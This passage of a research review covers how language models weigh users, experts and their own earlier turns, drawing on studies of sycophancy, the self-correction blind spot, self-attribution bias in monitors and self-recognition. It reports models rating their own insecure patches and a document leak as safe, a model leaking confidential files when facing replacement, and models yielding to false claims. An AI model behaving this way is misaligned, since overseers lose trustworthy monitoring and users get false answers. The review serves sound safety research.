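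Asking the models to reason didn't make them more selective. With an instruction to think step by step, harmful changes under a unanimously wrong group fell from 63.9% to 36.5%, but the models also accepted fewer corrections. A final request to reconsider cut harmful changes to 41.2% and helpful ones from 52.7% to 33.4%, largely because the models went back to their first answers. (The peers here spoke only once, unlike agents in simulated teams, which can influence one another over several rounds.)

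### The same argument with and without an expert label

Tang and Lin's main benchmark has 1,989 questions, each with an excerpt from a research abstract or a contract. The disagreeing source states only the opposite answer. Most models changed their answers more often when this source was described as an expert, by up to 6.9 points, but Gemini 2.0 Flash did so 1.9 points less often. The amount of filler text used to even out prompt length also varied between conditions, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the label's effect.

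A stricter version on about 250 questions removed the filler and gave the source an argument. GPT-4o-mini wrote two sentences defending each answer, and every model saw them attributed once to an anonymous assistant and once to an expert one. The prompts differed only in a sentence saying that the assistant specialised in the subject. The model's own first answer determined which side the source argued for but didn't appear in the prompt. The test therefore measures how the label affects a fresh decision, not whether a model changes an answer it has just given.

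Any extra sentence about a source might draw attention to the source, whatever the sentence says. Tang and Lin therefore also compared the expert description with a neutral one of similar length, which said that the assistant "was queried in a separate session earlier today". The table gives both results as differences in percentage points. An asterisk marks differences that are statistically significant for that model.

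| Model | Same argument: expert minus anonymous | Bare answer: expert minus neutral description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +4.8* | +3.0* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +5.6* | +1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.4* | +0.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.0 | +3.6* |
| Grok 4.5 | +1.2 | +2.4 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +2.4 | +2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +2.4 | 0.0 |

When the arguments were identical, the expert label made every model change its answer more often. The effect was smaller in the four newer models, averaging 2.0 points (95% interval 0.7 to 3.3). The label also lowered accuracy by 2.8 to 4.8 points in the three older models, though only GPT-4o-mini's drop is clearly distinguishable from zero.

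The neutral description accounts for part of the label's apparent effect. GPT-5.6 Terra changed 6.8% of its answers when an anonymous assistant disagreed, 10.0% when the description added the irrelevant detail about a separate session, and 13.6% when the assistant was described as an expert. Nearly half of the rise came from having any description at all. For GPT-4o-mini, the three figures were 3.0%, 4.4% and 7.4%. Tang and Lin used the neutral description only with bare answers, so some of the 4.8 points in the test with identical arguments may also come from the extra sentence.

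What remains looks like a modest mistake in this setting. The reader has both the excerpt and the argument, so by Yudkowsky's reasoning about the geologist, the author's expertise should add little. The models also responded erratically to wording. Adding "but they may be wrong" to the expert's description cut Claude Sonnet 4's changes from 7.8% to 1.4%, well below the 7.4% for an anonymous source, even though any source may be wrong. A stated record of past success was more informative, and it raised Grok 4.5's changes from 8.0% to 12.0%.

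An expert label could make the model favour whatever the expert says, or it could give extra force only to objections. To separate these effects, Tang and Lin also had the source agree with the model's first answer. If the label produces general deference, it should reduce answer changes under agreement by about as much as it increases them under disagreement. Llama 3.1 8B fits this pattern, with a rise of 8.0 points under disagreement and a fall of 10.2 under agreement. GPT-5.6 Terra is similar, with a rise of 6.8 and a fall of 4.8.

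For GPT-4o-mini, the label added 4.4 points when the source disagreed and made no difference when it agreed. Llama 3.3 70B was the only other model to show a clear sign of reacting specifically to disagreement. But the lack of a difference under agreement doesn't rule out general deference in GPT-4o-mini, because a model that almost never changes its answer when a source agrees can hardly change it less often. On the main benchmark, GPT-4o-mini changed only 3.4% of its answers when the prompt merely asked it to reconsider.

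Tang and Lin also tried telling models to revise only if the excerpt supported the change. This instruction cut harmful changes in three models from 171 to 76 when the expert gave only an answer. When the expert also gave an argument, the instruction clearly helped only Claude Sonnet 4, which abandoned 20.2% of its right answers instead of 24.7%.

### Whether sycophancy concerns the user

Shapira and colleagues argue that models revise their answers in response to claims from many sources, and that sycophancy is the case where a user's unsupported claim gets more weight than it deserves. In their view, the usual explanation of sycophancy puts too much emphasis on the user. It holds that models learn to seek approval because people give higher ratings to responses that agree with them, and training on those ratings rewards agreement.

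One study tested whether endorsing a wrong answer would move Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) away from the right one. The endorsement came from the user ("I believe the answer is ..."), a friend, a professor, a textbook or several independent experts. Every source changed some answers, but the credible outside sources did so far more often than the user. The models also followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% to 90%. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers in one prompt, models that changed their answer mostly chose the more credible source's answer.

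This shows that a model can accept a false claim without the user's endorsement. Users may still have extra influence, because an approval-seeking model could also defer to a professor. The models followed the user more often than a friend without credentials, which is a fairer comparison. Nothing in the prompt suggests that the user knows more than the friend, so part of the effect seems specific to the user.

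Shapira and colleagues also tested whether it matters that the user will see the answer. In one version of the prompt, they told the model that the user would see its answer and could reply. In another, they told it that only an independent grader would see the answer. Both versions included the instruction that the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's false claim shifted answers by a similar amount in both versions.

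Models that ignored the instructions about the audience would have produced the same result, so the experimenters added checks. They asked the models who would receive the answer. They also gave them a separate choice between an option that earned points only if the user received the response and one that earned a fixed number of points regardless. The better choice depended on the audience in only some versions.

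The result counts against the idea that models agree with users only when users are watching. But training on people's ratings may still make models agree out of habit, whether or not the user can see the answer, which would be a different version of the approval theory. Both prompts also said that approval didn't count towards the score, which may have removed the motive the test was meant to detect. So the dispute is partly about whether "approval-seeking" describes how the behaviour arose in training or what the model is responding to at the time.

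Evidence from inside the network also bears on the dispute. Shapira and colleagues found that disabling weights tied to sycophancy also weakened deference to other sources. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) changed models' agreement with users' false claims while leaving agreement with users' true claims largely intact.

How a model treats other sources matters when developers measure sycophancy, because a model that ignored everybody would get a perfect score on a test of sycophancy alone. In a further test, half of the questions were ones the model had first answered wrongly, and the prompt endorsed the right answer. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time, which makes Opus 5 look much less sycophantic. But when the same suggestion came from a credible source, the rates were 27% for Opus 5 and 98% for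 Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 yielded far more overall, but it also distinguished more sharply between the two sources, by 20 percentage points against 6.

System prompts that warned models against deferring to the user had the similar side effect of making them less willing to accept claims from credible sources, even though the prompts mentioned no source other than the user. The drop in deference to the user and the drop in acceptance of credible sources were closely correlated (0.87 in the four commercial models). However, the percentages for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 combine right and wrong suggestions, so they don't show how many useful corrections Opus 5 turned down.

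### Professions and rank

*Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026), a University of North Carolina study, had language models play both sides of a conversation between people of different rank, using 14 pairs of roles such as principal and teacher or judge and lawyer. It included no users who claimed a profession, so it didn't test PsyPost's suggestion, made when news outlets covered the study in August 2026, that safeguards might weaken if a user merely claimed to be a judge or a doctor.

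One agent tried to persuade the other, and GPT-5 judged whether it had succeeded. In all six models, higher-ranking persuaders succeeded more often, by 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, changed its position 25.0% of the time when the persuader's rank was lower and 30.9% when it was higher, averaged over the role pairs. In a separate test, agents complied with harmful requests 5 to 8% of the time when the speaker's rank was lower and 7 to 12% of the time when a higher-ranking speaker made the same requests.

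The persuasion result doesn't isolate the effect of attribution, because the text also varied. The experimenters took the first two turns of each conversation from an existing dataset, and the agents wrote the rest. A model playing a principal may argue differently from one playing a teacher. In the study's collaborative conversations, GPT-4.1 used "we" more and "I" less when it played the senior role.

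Reversing the ranks also changes the listener's role, since a teacher who hears from a principal becomes a principal who hears from a teacher. A model's assigned status can greatly affect its own behaviour. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), status framing shifted the stronger model's deference rate by 39 percentage points. The six-point difference for Qwen could therefore come from the persuader's rank, the persuader's words or the listener's role.

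Vijjini said in the Science News article *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* that models copy the dynamics of the human conversations they learn from. The paper offers limited support for this. Rank had similar effects on two models before and after they were trained on human preferences, so that training probably didn't create the effects. Larger models were less affected than smaller ones from the same family.

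Vijjini and colleagues also tried to remove the effect with a prompt that described it and asked the models not to show it. The prompt cut the rate at which lower-ranking speakers persuaded GPT-5 from 15.7% to 1.6%, and the rate for higher-ranking speakers from 18.2% to 1.8%. The gap between the ranks nearly vanished, but only because speakers of either rank now rarely persuaded GPT-5.

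## The same text as the model's own turn and as someone else's

In ordinary use, nobody tells a model "you wrote this". To test the effect of the message role alone, experimenters can put the same passage in the assistant's turn in one version of a conversation and in the user's message in another, without saying in either who wrote it.

### One error in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, used this design to find out why models fail to correct their own mistakes. A model may be unable to detect a mistake, or it may be able to detect it but still not correct it. If the model corrects the same mistake in a user's message, an inability to detect it can't be the reason.

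In the simplest example, the question is "What is the answer of 1 + 1?" and the inserted error is "The answer is 3." When the user asked the question and the error appeared in the assistant's turn, the model ended its turn there, leaving 3 as its answer. When both sentences were in the user's message, the model replied that 3 was wrong and gave 2.

The benchmark has 286 trivial items of this kind, 1,313 school maths problems in which GPT-4.1 had added a mistake to the worked solution, and 448 harder problems with mistakes that language models had really made. For each model, Tsui calculated a *blind-spot rate* from the share of correct final answers in the two positions:

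$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the model's turn})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

On the trivial items, Llama 3.1 8B reached the right answer 79.7% of the time when the error was in the user's turn and 13.6% when it was in the model's own. Its blind spot rate is the relative drop between the two, 1 − 0.136/0.797, or about 83%. A rate of zero would mean the model was equally accurate in both cases.

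Across fourteen open models that answer without a separate reasoning phase, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. It was lower in two Claude models, at 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Even Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of the trivial errors in a user's message but only 42.7% of them in its own turn. Tsui could test only a handful of commercial models because few let a developer write in the assistant's turn.

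Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the average blind spot by 89.3%, to about 7%. The table shows the average share of correct final answers for the fourteen open models.

| Test set | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's turn | Error in the model's turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School maths, added mistake | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
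| Harder maths, real mistakes | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

"Wait" doesn't change who appears to have written the error, so apparent authorship alone can't explain why models fail to correct it. But every item contained an error, so these figures can't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

Moving the error also changes the model's task. The model has to reply to a user's message, but after "The answer is 3." in its own turn, it only has to continue the text, and the most likely continuation of a finished answer is to stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the speaker from the effect of position in the conversation, and limits the conclusion to conversational role, not authorship.

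### Training data that rarely shows a correction

Tsui's explanation is that training data seldom shows anyone correcting themselves. People who write example answers submit polished versions, and people who compare answers prefer the ones without false starts. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on" in the data used to train chat models. In five common collections, the median example had none. In two collections of text generated by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the medians were 30 and 170. These counts exaggerate the contrast because reasoning text is much longer and "However" often doesn't signal a correction, but the contrast is still very large.

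A training experiment supports the explanation more directly. Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 short reasoning traces, over 98% of them on subjects other than maths, and the blind spot fell by 76%. On the school maths problems, the model recovered from 36.3% of the errors in its own turn, up from 1.9%. It also corrected fewer of the user's errors (55.6%, down from 65.2%), so a small part of the narrowing in the gap did not come from better self-correction.

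Qwen3-32B can run with its reasoning phase on or off, which allows a comparison of the two modes with the same weights. Averaged over the three test sets, it recovered from errors in its own turn 4.5% of the time with reasoning off, 79.3% with reasoning off and "Wait" added, and 89.4% with reasoning on. The result with "Wait" shows that the model could already correct most of these errors without its reasoning phase. Reasoning models had a blind spot near zero, and some did slightly better with errors in their own turn than in someone else's.

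But a model can recover from an error without writing "Wait" or a similar phrase. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserted arithmetic errors into models' reasoning and compared the visible reasoning with the final answer. In 55 to 78% of cases, DeepSeek's R1 models gave the right answer even though the reasoning left the error uncorrected. They corrected it openly in fewer than 6%. On the same problems, Qwen3-4B recovered openly in 42.7% of cases. Counts of correction words therefore miss the recoveries that models make without announcing them.

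### The spectral account

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a mathematical reason why generating a token would suppress the detection of its error. A model's internal state after token $t$ is a long list of numbers, $h_t$. A small disturbance to one state changes the next, and the matrix $J_t$ describes how. Multiplying these matrices over $T$ tokens gives an error-propagation operator:

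$$F_T = J_T \, J_{T-1} \cdots J_2 \, J_1$$

The spectral radius $\rho$ of $F_T$ is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. When $F_T$ is applied repeatedly, disturbances die out if $\rho$ is below 1, and at least one kind grows if $\rho$ is above 1. Petrova and Vejsiu treat a model's own error as a disturbance and argue that when $\rho$ is at least 1, the error persists, the model becomes at least as confident in the wrong continuation as in the right one, and it can't detect the mistake. They report a $\rho$ of 1.31 and a blind spot of 64.2% for Llama 3 8B, compared with 0.74 and 7.4% for the reasoning model QwQ-32B.

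The theory does not fit well with the finding it is meant to explain. Its proof assumes that a user's error enters as a fixed token, while the model's own error enters as a disturbance to the internal state. But in Tsui's experiment both errors were inserted tokens and the same network processed both, so nothing in the operator distinguishes them.

Petrova and Vejsiu's treatment of "Wait" is no better. They derive $(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$ as the minimum strength a correction word needs, but the algebra in their proof gives a maximum. Either way, the threshold falls to zero as $\rho$ approaches 1 and is meaningless above 1, where their theory places the blind spot. To reproduce the 89.3% result, they use a $\rho$ of 0.95, at which, by their own theorem, there is no blind spot to remove.

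They also conclude that models need reinforcement learning (training by reward) to acquire self-correction and can't learn it from example texts. But their theorem covers only examples without errors, and training on Tsui's 5,306 traces, which were also example texts, removed three quarters of the blind spot. The measured link between $\rho$ and the blind spot may still be worth following up, but the training-data account is a much stronger explanation.

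### Rating an action in the same conversation or a fresh one

Tsui's models had to notice an error unprompted. A *monitor*, a model that checks actions for mistakes or danger, is told to look for one. When the monitor is the same model that acted, a developer can ask for the verdict in the same conversation or paste the action into a new one. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, compared three formats in ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI:

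- **Fresh conversation.** The action appears in a user's message, with no hint that the model produced it.
- **Same turn.** The model produces the action and rates it in one response.
- **Previous turn.** The action stands in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asks for a rating.

In one coding task, the models wrote patches for real software problems from SWE-bench, a standard collection with tests that determine whether a patch works, and rated each patch's correctness. In a second, the experimenters planted fake maintainers' comments in the source files with instructions to do something unsafe, such as write a database query open to attack. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed those instructions, then asked the models how risky each patch was and whether to approve it.

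For computer use, the models rated 200 prepared situations. Half were phishing or scam emails, and the rest included malware pop-ups and genuine system notices. In a separate simulation, a model handling a company's email faced replacement and could forward confidential documents to outsiders.

GPT-5's ratings of its own patches show the effect on correctness. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one. It was 0.99 in a fresh conversation, 0.92 when the patch stood in a previous turn and 0.89 in the same turn. GPT-5 mainly raised its ratings of broken patches, which is the worst way for a monitor to be generous. (Predicting test results almost perfectly without running the tests suggests that the broken patches were fairly easy to spot, so the drop could be larger or smaller on harder code.)

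The models rated their insecure patches as less risky when the patches were in their own turn. In one setting, this made them five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed a planted instruction. In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a real leak of documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 after committing the leak itself. Reversals in which a model rated its own action as riskier were five to ten times rarer. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, a precursor to the study, found that models forced to click a phishing link rated the click 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

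The computer-use comparison has two limitations. In the fresh conversation the action is a proposal, while in the other formats it has already happened, and a rater might reasonably judge a completed click differently from a proposed one. Khullar and colleagues also excluded cases in which a model denied having taken the harmful action or substituted a safer one, and models may have been most critical in those cases.

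Labels saying who wrote the patch affected risk scores much less than the patch's position in the conversation did. When the patch stayed in the user's message and only the label changed ("your action", "another model's action" or nothing), each model's average scores typically differed by no more than 0.5 points out of 10. A 0.5-point difference is about 5% of the scale, close to the 7% shift that Chae and colleagues found with "own" and "other" labels, so the two results conflict less than their descriptions suggest. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently improve its results.

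### Why tests on borrowed text look too good

Developers usually test a monitor by collecting a fixed set of actions and measuring how well the monitor sorts them. To test a self-monitor, they prefill each action in the assistant's turn, so that the model appears to have taken it. This method takes little work, is repeatable, and tests every monitor on the same examples.

Khullar and colleagues found that a fixed test set can miss this bias because it contains little or no *on-policy* text, meaning text generated by the model being tested. When they put GPT-5's patches into Claude Sonnet 4's turn and asked Sonnet 4 to rate them, its AUROC was 0.99 in both the same-turn and previous-turn formats. When GPT-5 rated the same patches, which it had actually written, its AUROC was 0.89 in the same-turn format and 0.92 in the previous-turn format. Across pairs of models, ratings shifted most when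 the judge had written the text itself, and the shift often vanished when another model had written it.

The loss matters more than a fall from 0.99 to 0.89 might suggest. Suppose that the ratings of working and broken patches each follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and that the developer tolerates false alarms on 5% of working patches. With $\Phi$ again the cumulative normal distribution and $A$ the AUROC, the monitor catches this share of the broken ones:

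$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(A) - 1.645\right)$$

It catches 95% of broken patches at 0.99, 63% at 0.92 and 54% at 0.89. A developer who relied on the borrowed patches would expect it to miss one broken patch in twenty, when it would actually miss nearly half.

The bias can appear to reverse when the model did not write the text attributed to it. When the ten models rated the harmfulness of prepared essays presented as their own, seven were harsher on average than in the neutral version, by up to 2.42 points for Gemma 3 27B, and three were more lenient. However, models also underrated the risk of the 200 prepared computer-use situations, which they had not produced either.

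### Habit, consistency, blind spots or recognition

The two main studies got different results, probably because they gave the models different tasks. Tsui found a large effect with errors the models had never made, while Khullar and colleagues found little effect with another model's code. When a model continues its own turn, nothing prompts it to recheck the text, so lacking a habit of correcting itself matters a great deal. A request for a rating prompts a recheck, much as "Wait" does, and would remove most of that problem. Any remaining leniency needs another explanation, particularly because it persists in reasoning models, which have the habit.

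Shared blind spots can't explain this, because GPT-5 sorted its own patches almost perfectly in a fresh conversation. If it couldn't detect their faults, it would have missed them there too.

Gaps in a model's knowledge do limit self-review in general, because they cause many of its real mistakes. Tsui took errors that three small open models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented them in a user's message. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the test set. Some of those catches may be luck, since a model that answers again sometimes gets the right answer regardless of who made the error. Stronger models may benefit less from a second look. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that weaker models corrected 1.6 to 1.7 times as large a share of their errors as a stronger one, and suggests that a strong model's remaining errors are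 deeper.

There is better evidence that models tend to stick to their earlier answers. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a city, gave them advice supposedly from another model, and asked again. The second prompt either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. Some of the changes with a hidden answer are noise from sampling a second time. But seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points, even though a model's own earlier answer is not new evidence.

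In another test, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the experimenters sometimes replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. It abandoned the false answer 74.5% of the time and its real answer 8.8% of the time, so it wasn't simply copying the answer it saw. A visible answer has the most influence when the model is somewhat uncertain.

An answer in the model's own turn also affects its answers to different questions. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) placed a "Yes" or "No" in the model's turn after a question such as whether chess is a sport, then asked whether chess is physically demanding. In 22 open models, the inserted answer shifted the odds of the next one, though the conversation included no request for consistency. Removing one internal signal left at most 17% of the shift. Armstrong compared "Yes" with "No" only in the model's own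 turn, so the result can't show whether someone else's answer would have a smaller effect.

Guey and Bougault found no sign that models defend their own drafts, as a strong tendency towards consistency would predict. Four mid-range models wrote drafts that broke a simple instruction, such as "respond in all capital letters", and a program confirmed that a proposed edit fixed the fault. In 85 comparisons, the model that had written the draft, asked in the same conversation, rejected the edit 15.3% of the time. A model from another family, asked in a fresh conversation, rejected it 20.4% of the time. The 95% interval for the difference runs from the writer rejecting the edit 12.9 percentage points less often to 2.7 points more often.

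The outside models varied widely in strictness, rejecting from 8.8% to 43.6% of the edits, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of authorship. Still, the writers accepted about 85% of valid corrections. But accepting someone else's correction is easier than finding the fault oneself, so a model could accept valid corrections and still overrate its own patch.

Recognition of its own text might make a model lenient by itself, without any help from position. But then the leniency should appear in fresh conversations as well. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, *Self Attribution Bias: When AI Monitors Go Easy on Themselves*, the researchers report minimal leniency there: with the patch in a user's message, models rated their own code about as they rated other models' code. (A preference between two rival outputs is a separate matter.)

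The leniency therefore seems to occur only when the model wrote the text and the text appears in the model's own turn. Khullar and colleagues infer that the model recognises its answer in some way. A pull towards consistency could produce the same pattern if it is weak when text in the assistant's turn doesn't read like something the model would have written. Recognition would then be part of how consistency works. The experiments don't separate these two explanations.

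### Review in a fresh conversation

As a remedy, Khullar and colleagues recommend that the developer copy the action, with whatever context the judge needs, into a user message in a new conversation and ask for the verdict there. This takes more computation than asking a follow-up question in the same conversation, which can reuse computation the model has already done.

Reviewing in a fresh conversation removes the leniency but doesn't make the model a more capable reviewer. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 samples of code, documentation and presentation scripts, inserted five errors in each, and compared four kinds of review by the same model. The score is F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported problems that were real.

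| Review | F1 |
|---|---|
| Fresh conversation, text only | 28.6% |
| Same conversation, one review | 27.1% |
| Fresh conversation, text and original request | 23.8% |
| Same conversation, second review after the first | 21.7% |

A fresh review clearly beat a second review in the same conversation. Its lead over a single review in the same conversation could easily be chance (p = 0.26). Song first reported that lead as significant. Song then excluded one run of the single review because its records couldn't be verified, and found that the fresh review ranked first in only one of three runs. All the surviving records are transcriptions, not the model's raw output, so even the clearer result needs repeating.

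The small difference fits the on-policy pattern. Opus 4.6 wrote the texts, but Song inserted the errors, so the model was never judging its own mistakes. Even the fresh reviewer found only 27% of the inserted errors.

Some methods depend on asking a model about its answer in the same conversation. *Confessions*, for example, use the previous-turn format to ask a model whether it did anything wrong in the answer it just gave. Developers who use such a method can still measure the leniency if they have the model rate actions it has just taken and compare those ratings with ratings from a fresh conversation.

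## Tests of whether models recognise their own writing

A blind condition hides the author's name but not the style, so a judge that recognises the author from the style may still be influenced by who wrote the text. Recognition is also one of the two remaining explanations for GPT-5's leniency towards its own patches.

*Self-recognition* is a model's ability to tell its own output from text by other models or people. In a paired test, the model sees two texts and picks its own. *AwarenessBench* (2026), for example, has a model continue a 128-character opening, then shows it the result beside the human original and asks which of the two writers it is. A model can pass by choosing whichever text sounds more like a chatbot. In a single-text test, the model has to name the author of one passage without a second text for comparison. In other tests, the experimenter alters the model's earlier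 turn in a conversation and asks whether the model wrote it. The model might then also draw on what it had been about to say.

### One text and no list of candidates

In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access and no list of candidate authors. The researchers prompted them to list their observations with quotations, weigh them and name the deciding factor.

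Current models can tell human writing from AI writing almost perfectly. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 97% of fully AI-written texts and only one of 9,687 English texts by people, which matches Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, averaged 55% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 94%. A self-recognition test that pairs a model's text with a human's may therefore measure little more than the model's ability to spot AI writing.

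To see whether models can tell AIs apart, Desai and colleagues collected 2,542 stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies, all written from the same prompts. Five models then named the developer, model family and version behind each text. The table shows the percentage of texts they got right.

| Detector | Company, texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Company, texts by the other eight | Exact model, all texts |
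|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8 | 35.1 | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8 | 19.8 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5 | 12.0 | 7.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The detectors were better at naming the exact model when it had been public for longer. Fable 5.2 was right for 64% of the texts by the three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. The detectors usually named an older model from the same company instead. Opus 5.5 still named the right company for nearly all texts by Sol and Argon, which were released after it, so a company's style seems to carry over from one version to the next.

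The detectors consistently misattributed texts by newer open models. Fable 5.2 attributed 93% of the texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% of those by K2.6 to Moonshot, which developed the Kimi models, but none of those by K3. The three strongest detectors attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. They also attributed most texts by Grok 4.7, Qwen3.8 Max and two MiniMax models to GPT.

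Desai and colleagues connect these errors with reports of *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs. A detector might also guess a famous name when a style is unfamiliar. The detectors' explanations suggest distillation for K3 and GLM-5.3, because all three detectors mentioned a dry wit that they also found in Claude's texts but seldom in those of earlier Kimi and GLM models. For most other open-model texts that they attributed to Claude, they cited few of Claude's distinctive traits, which looks more like guessing.

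As a result, when Fable 5.2 named Anthropic, it was right only 51% of the time. Only four of the 34 models that wrote the texts were Anthropic's, so the figure would be far higher in a test limited to models from the three big companies. A Claude judge that favoured text it attributed to Claude would also favour text by Kimi K3.

Models can also identify individual people from their writing. Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer of 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, none of which had ever been public. Its success rate was 76% for reviewers it rated very familiar and zero for those it rated unknown. Paraphrasing makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. On a separate set of private reviews, a paraphrase by Argon cut the success rates of Argon and Opus 5.5 from about 41% to about 15%.

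### A model's own text against everyone else's

Self-recognition in the strict sense requires a model to identify its own text better than it identifies other models' text, or better than other models identify its text. A Claude model that recognises Claude's style and GPT's equally easily shows that it can recognise styles, but not that it has any special ability to recognise its own.

The models showed no advantage in recognising their own company's writing or their own. Opus 5.5 named the right company for 95.7% of the texts by Anthropic's models, 97.7% of OpenAI's and 99.7% of Google's. On the 74 texts it had written itself, Opus 5.5 named Anthropic 84% of the time, compared with 96% for Google's Argon and 97% for Fable 5.2. GPT-6.1 Sol scored highest on its own company's texts (83%), but it answered OpenAI or Anthropic for almost everything, so its score reflects that habit more than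 recognition.

Opus 5.5 also never gave its exact name as the author of its own writing. That isn't strong evidence against self-recognition, because a model can recognise its own style without having learned the name its developer later gave it. In *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 ruled out "gpt-5" as a candidate on the grounds that OpenAI hadn't released it yet.

Bai and colleagues reported that models generally failed to recognise their own writing. Each of ten models judged 1,000 texts of about 100 words and 1,000 of about 500 words, a tenth of which it had written. When asked whether they had written a text, the models were right 82% of the time on the short texts and 72% on the long ones. Always answering "no" would have scored 90%. When asked to choose the writer from a list of all ten models, they were right 10 to 11% of the time, about the same as guessing.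 On the long texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model.

Earlier results were mixed. Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Panickssery and colleagues found that models had some ability to recognise their own writing, while Davidson and colleagues found that models simply picked the answer they thought best. According to *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025), Ackerman and colleagues found that the chat version of Llama 3 8B could recognise its own text across several tasks, but the base model, which had no chat training, did poorly.

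The 2025 and 2026 results conflict less than they seem to, because accuracy at naming the exact model was near chance in 2025 and the task remains nearly impossible for recent models. Models have clearly improved at naming the company, which Bai and colleagues did not score in that test. Some of GPT-5's denials also came from caution, as its reasoning described claiming authorship without certainty as a bad idea.

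Llama 3.1 70B seems to label as its own whatever sounds like the default assistant. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, asked it whether it had written various one-sentence news summaries. It gave the answer "me" a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries and close to zero for people's. But the probability was similarly high for summaries by the base model, and only 0.05 for summaries Llama had written under an instruction to be a pirate. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found a similar limit in models' descriptions of their own behaviour, which mostly describe AI assistants in general. Asking in the first person didn't make the descriptions more specific to the model.

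### Altered turns in a conversation

*Prefill awareness* is a model's ability to notice that someone else wrote or changed part of its side of a conversation. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested it with trivial choices, such as between indie and blockbuster games. They started with 1,527 questions and, for each of eight models, kept only those the model answered the same way in seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for one option as the start of the model's reasoning, the first roughly 25 words of its answer, or a complete earlier turn.

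Afterwards they asked whether all of its previous content was its own, and the model had to answer "me" or "not me" at once. The score is balanced accuracy, which is 50% for guessing:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of altered turns flagged} + \text{share of genuine turns accepted})$$

Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 55% and 68% when the inserted text argued against its preference, depending on where the text appeared. It accepted every genuine turn, so those scores mean it caught only 9% to 35% of the insertions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash also scored above chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 flagged almost nothing.

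In tests with inserted reasoning, letting Opus 4.5 think before it answered raised its balanced accuracy from about 70% to 96%. Accuracy also depended heavily on the wording of the question, and fell when the question didn't mention tampering.

Part of this success came from the experiment's format. Developers can't write in Claude's hidden reasoning, so Wang and colleagues put the inserted reasoning in the visible reply, inside a tag that Opus 4.5 rarely uses for casual questions. Opus 4.5 cited an odd structure, mainly that tag, in 97% of its explanations for flagging inserted reasoning. For inserted openings, it cited a voice unlike its own in 77% of explanations. For inserted earlier turns, it cited the voice in 69% and a contradiction, usually with the answer it had just given, in 50%.

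Style also had a strong effect on detection. The tested model itself wrote the basic version of each insertion, and other models then rephrased it without changing the argument. Rephrasing multiplied the odds of detection by about 5 for Opus 4.5, 6 for Sonnet 4.5 and 23 for Haiku 4.5, but made no difference for Gemini 3 Flash.

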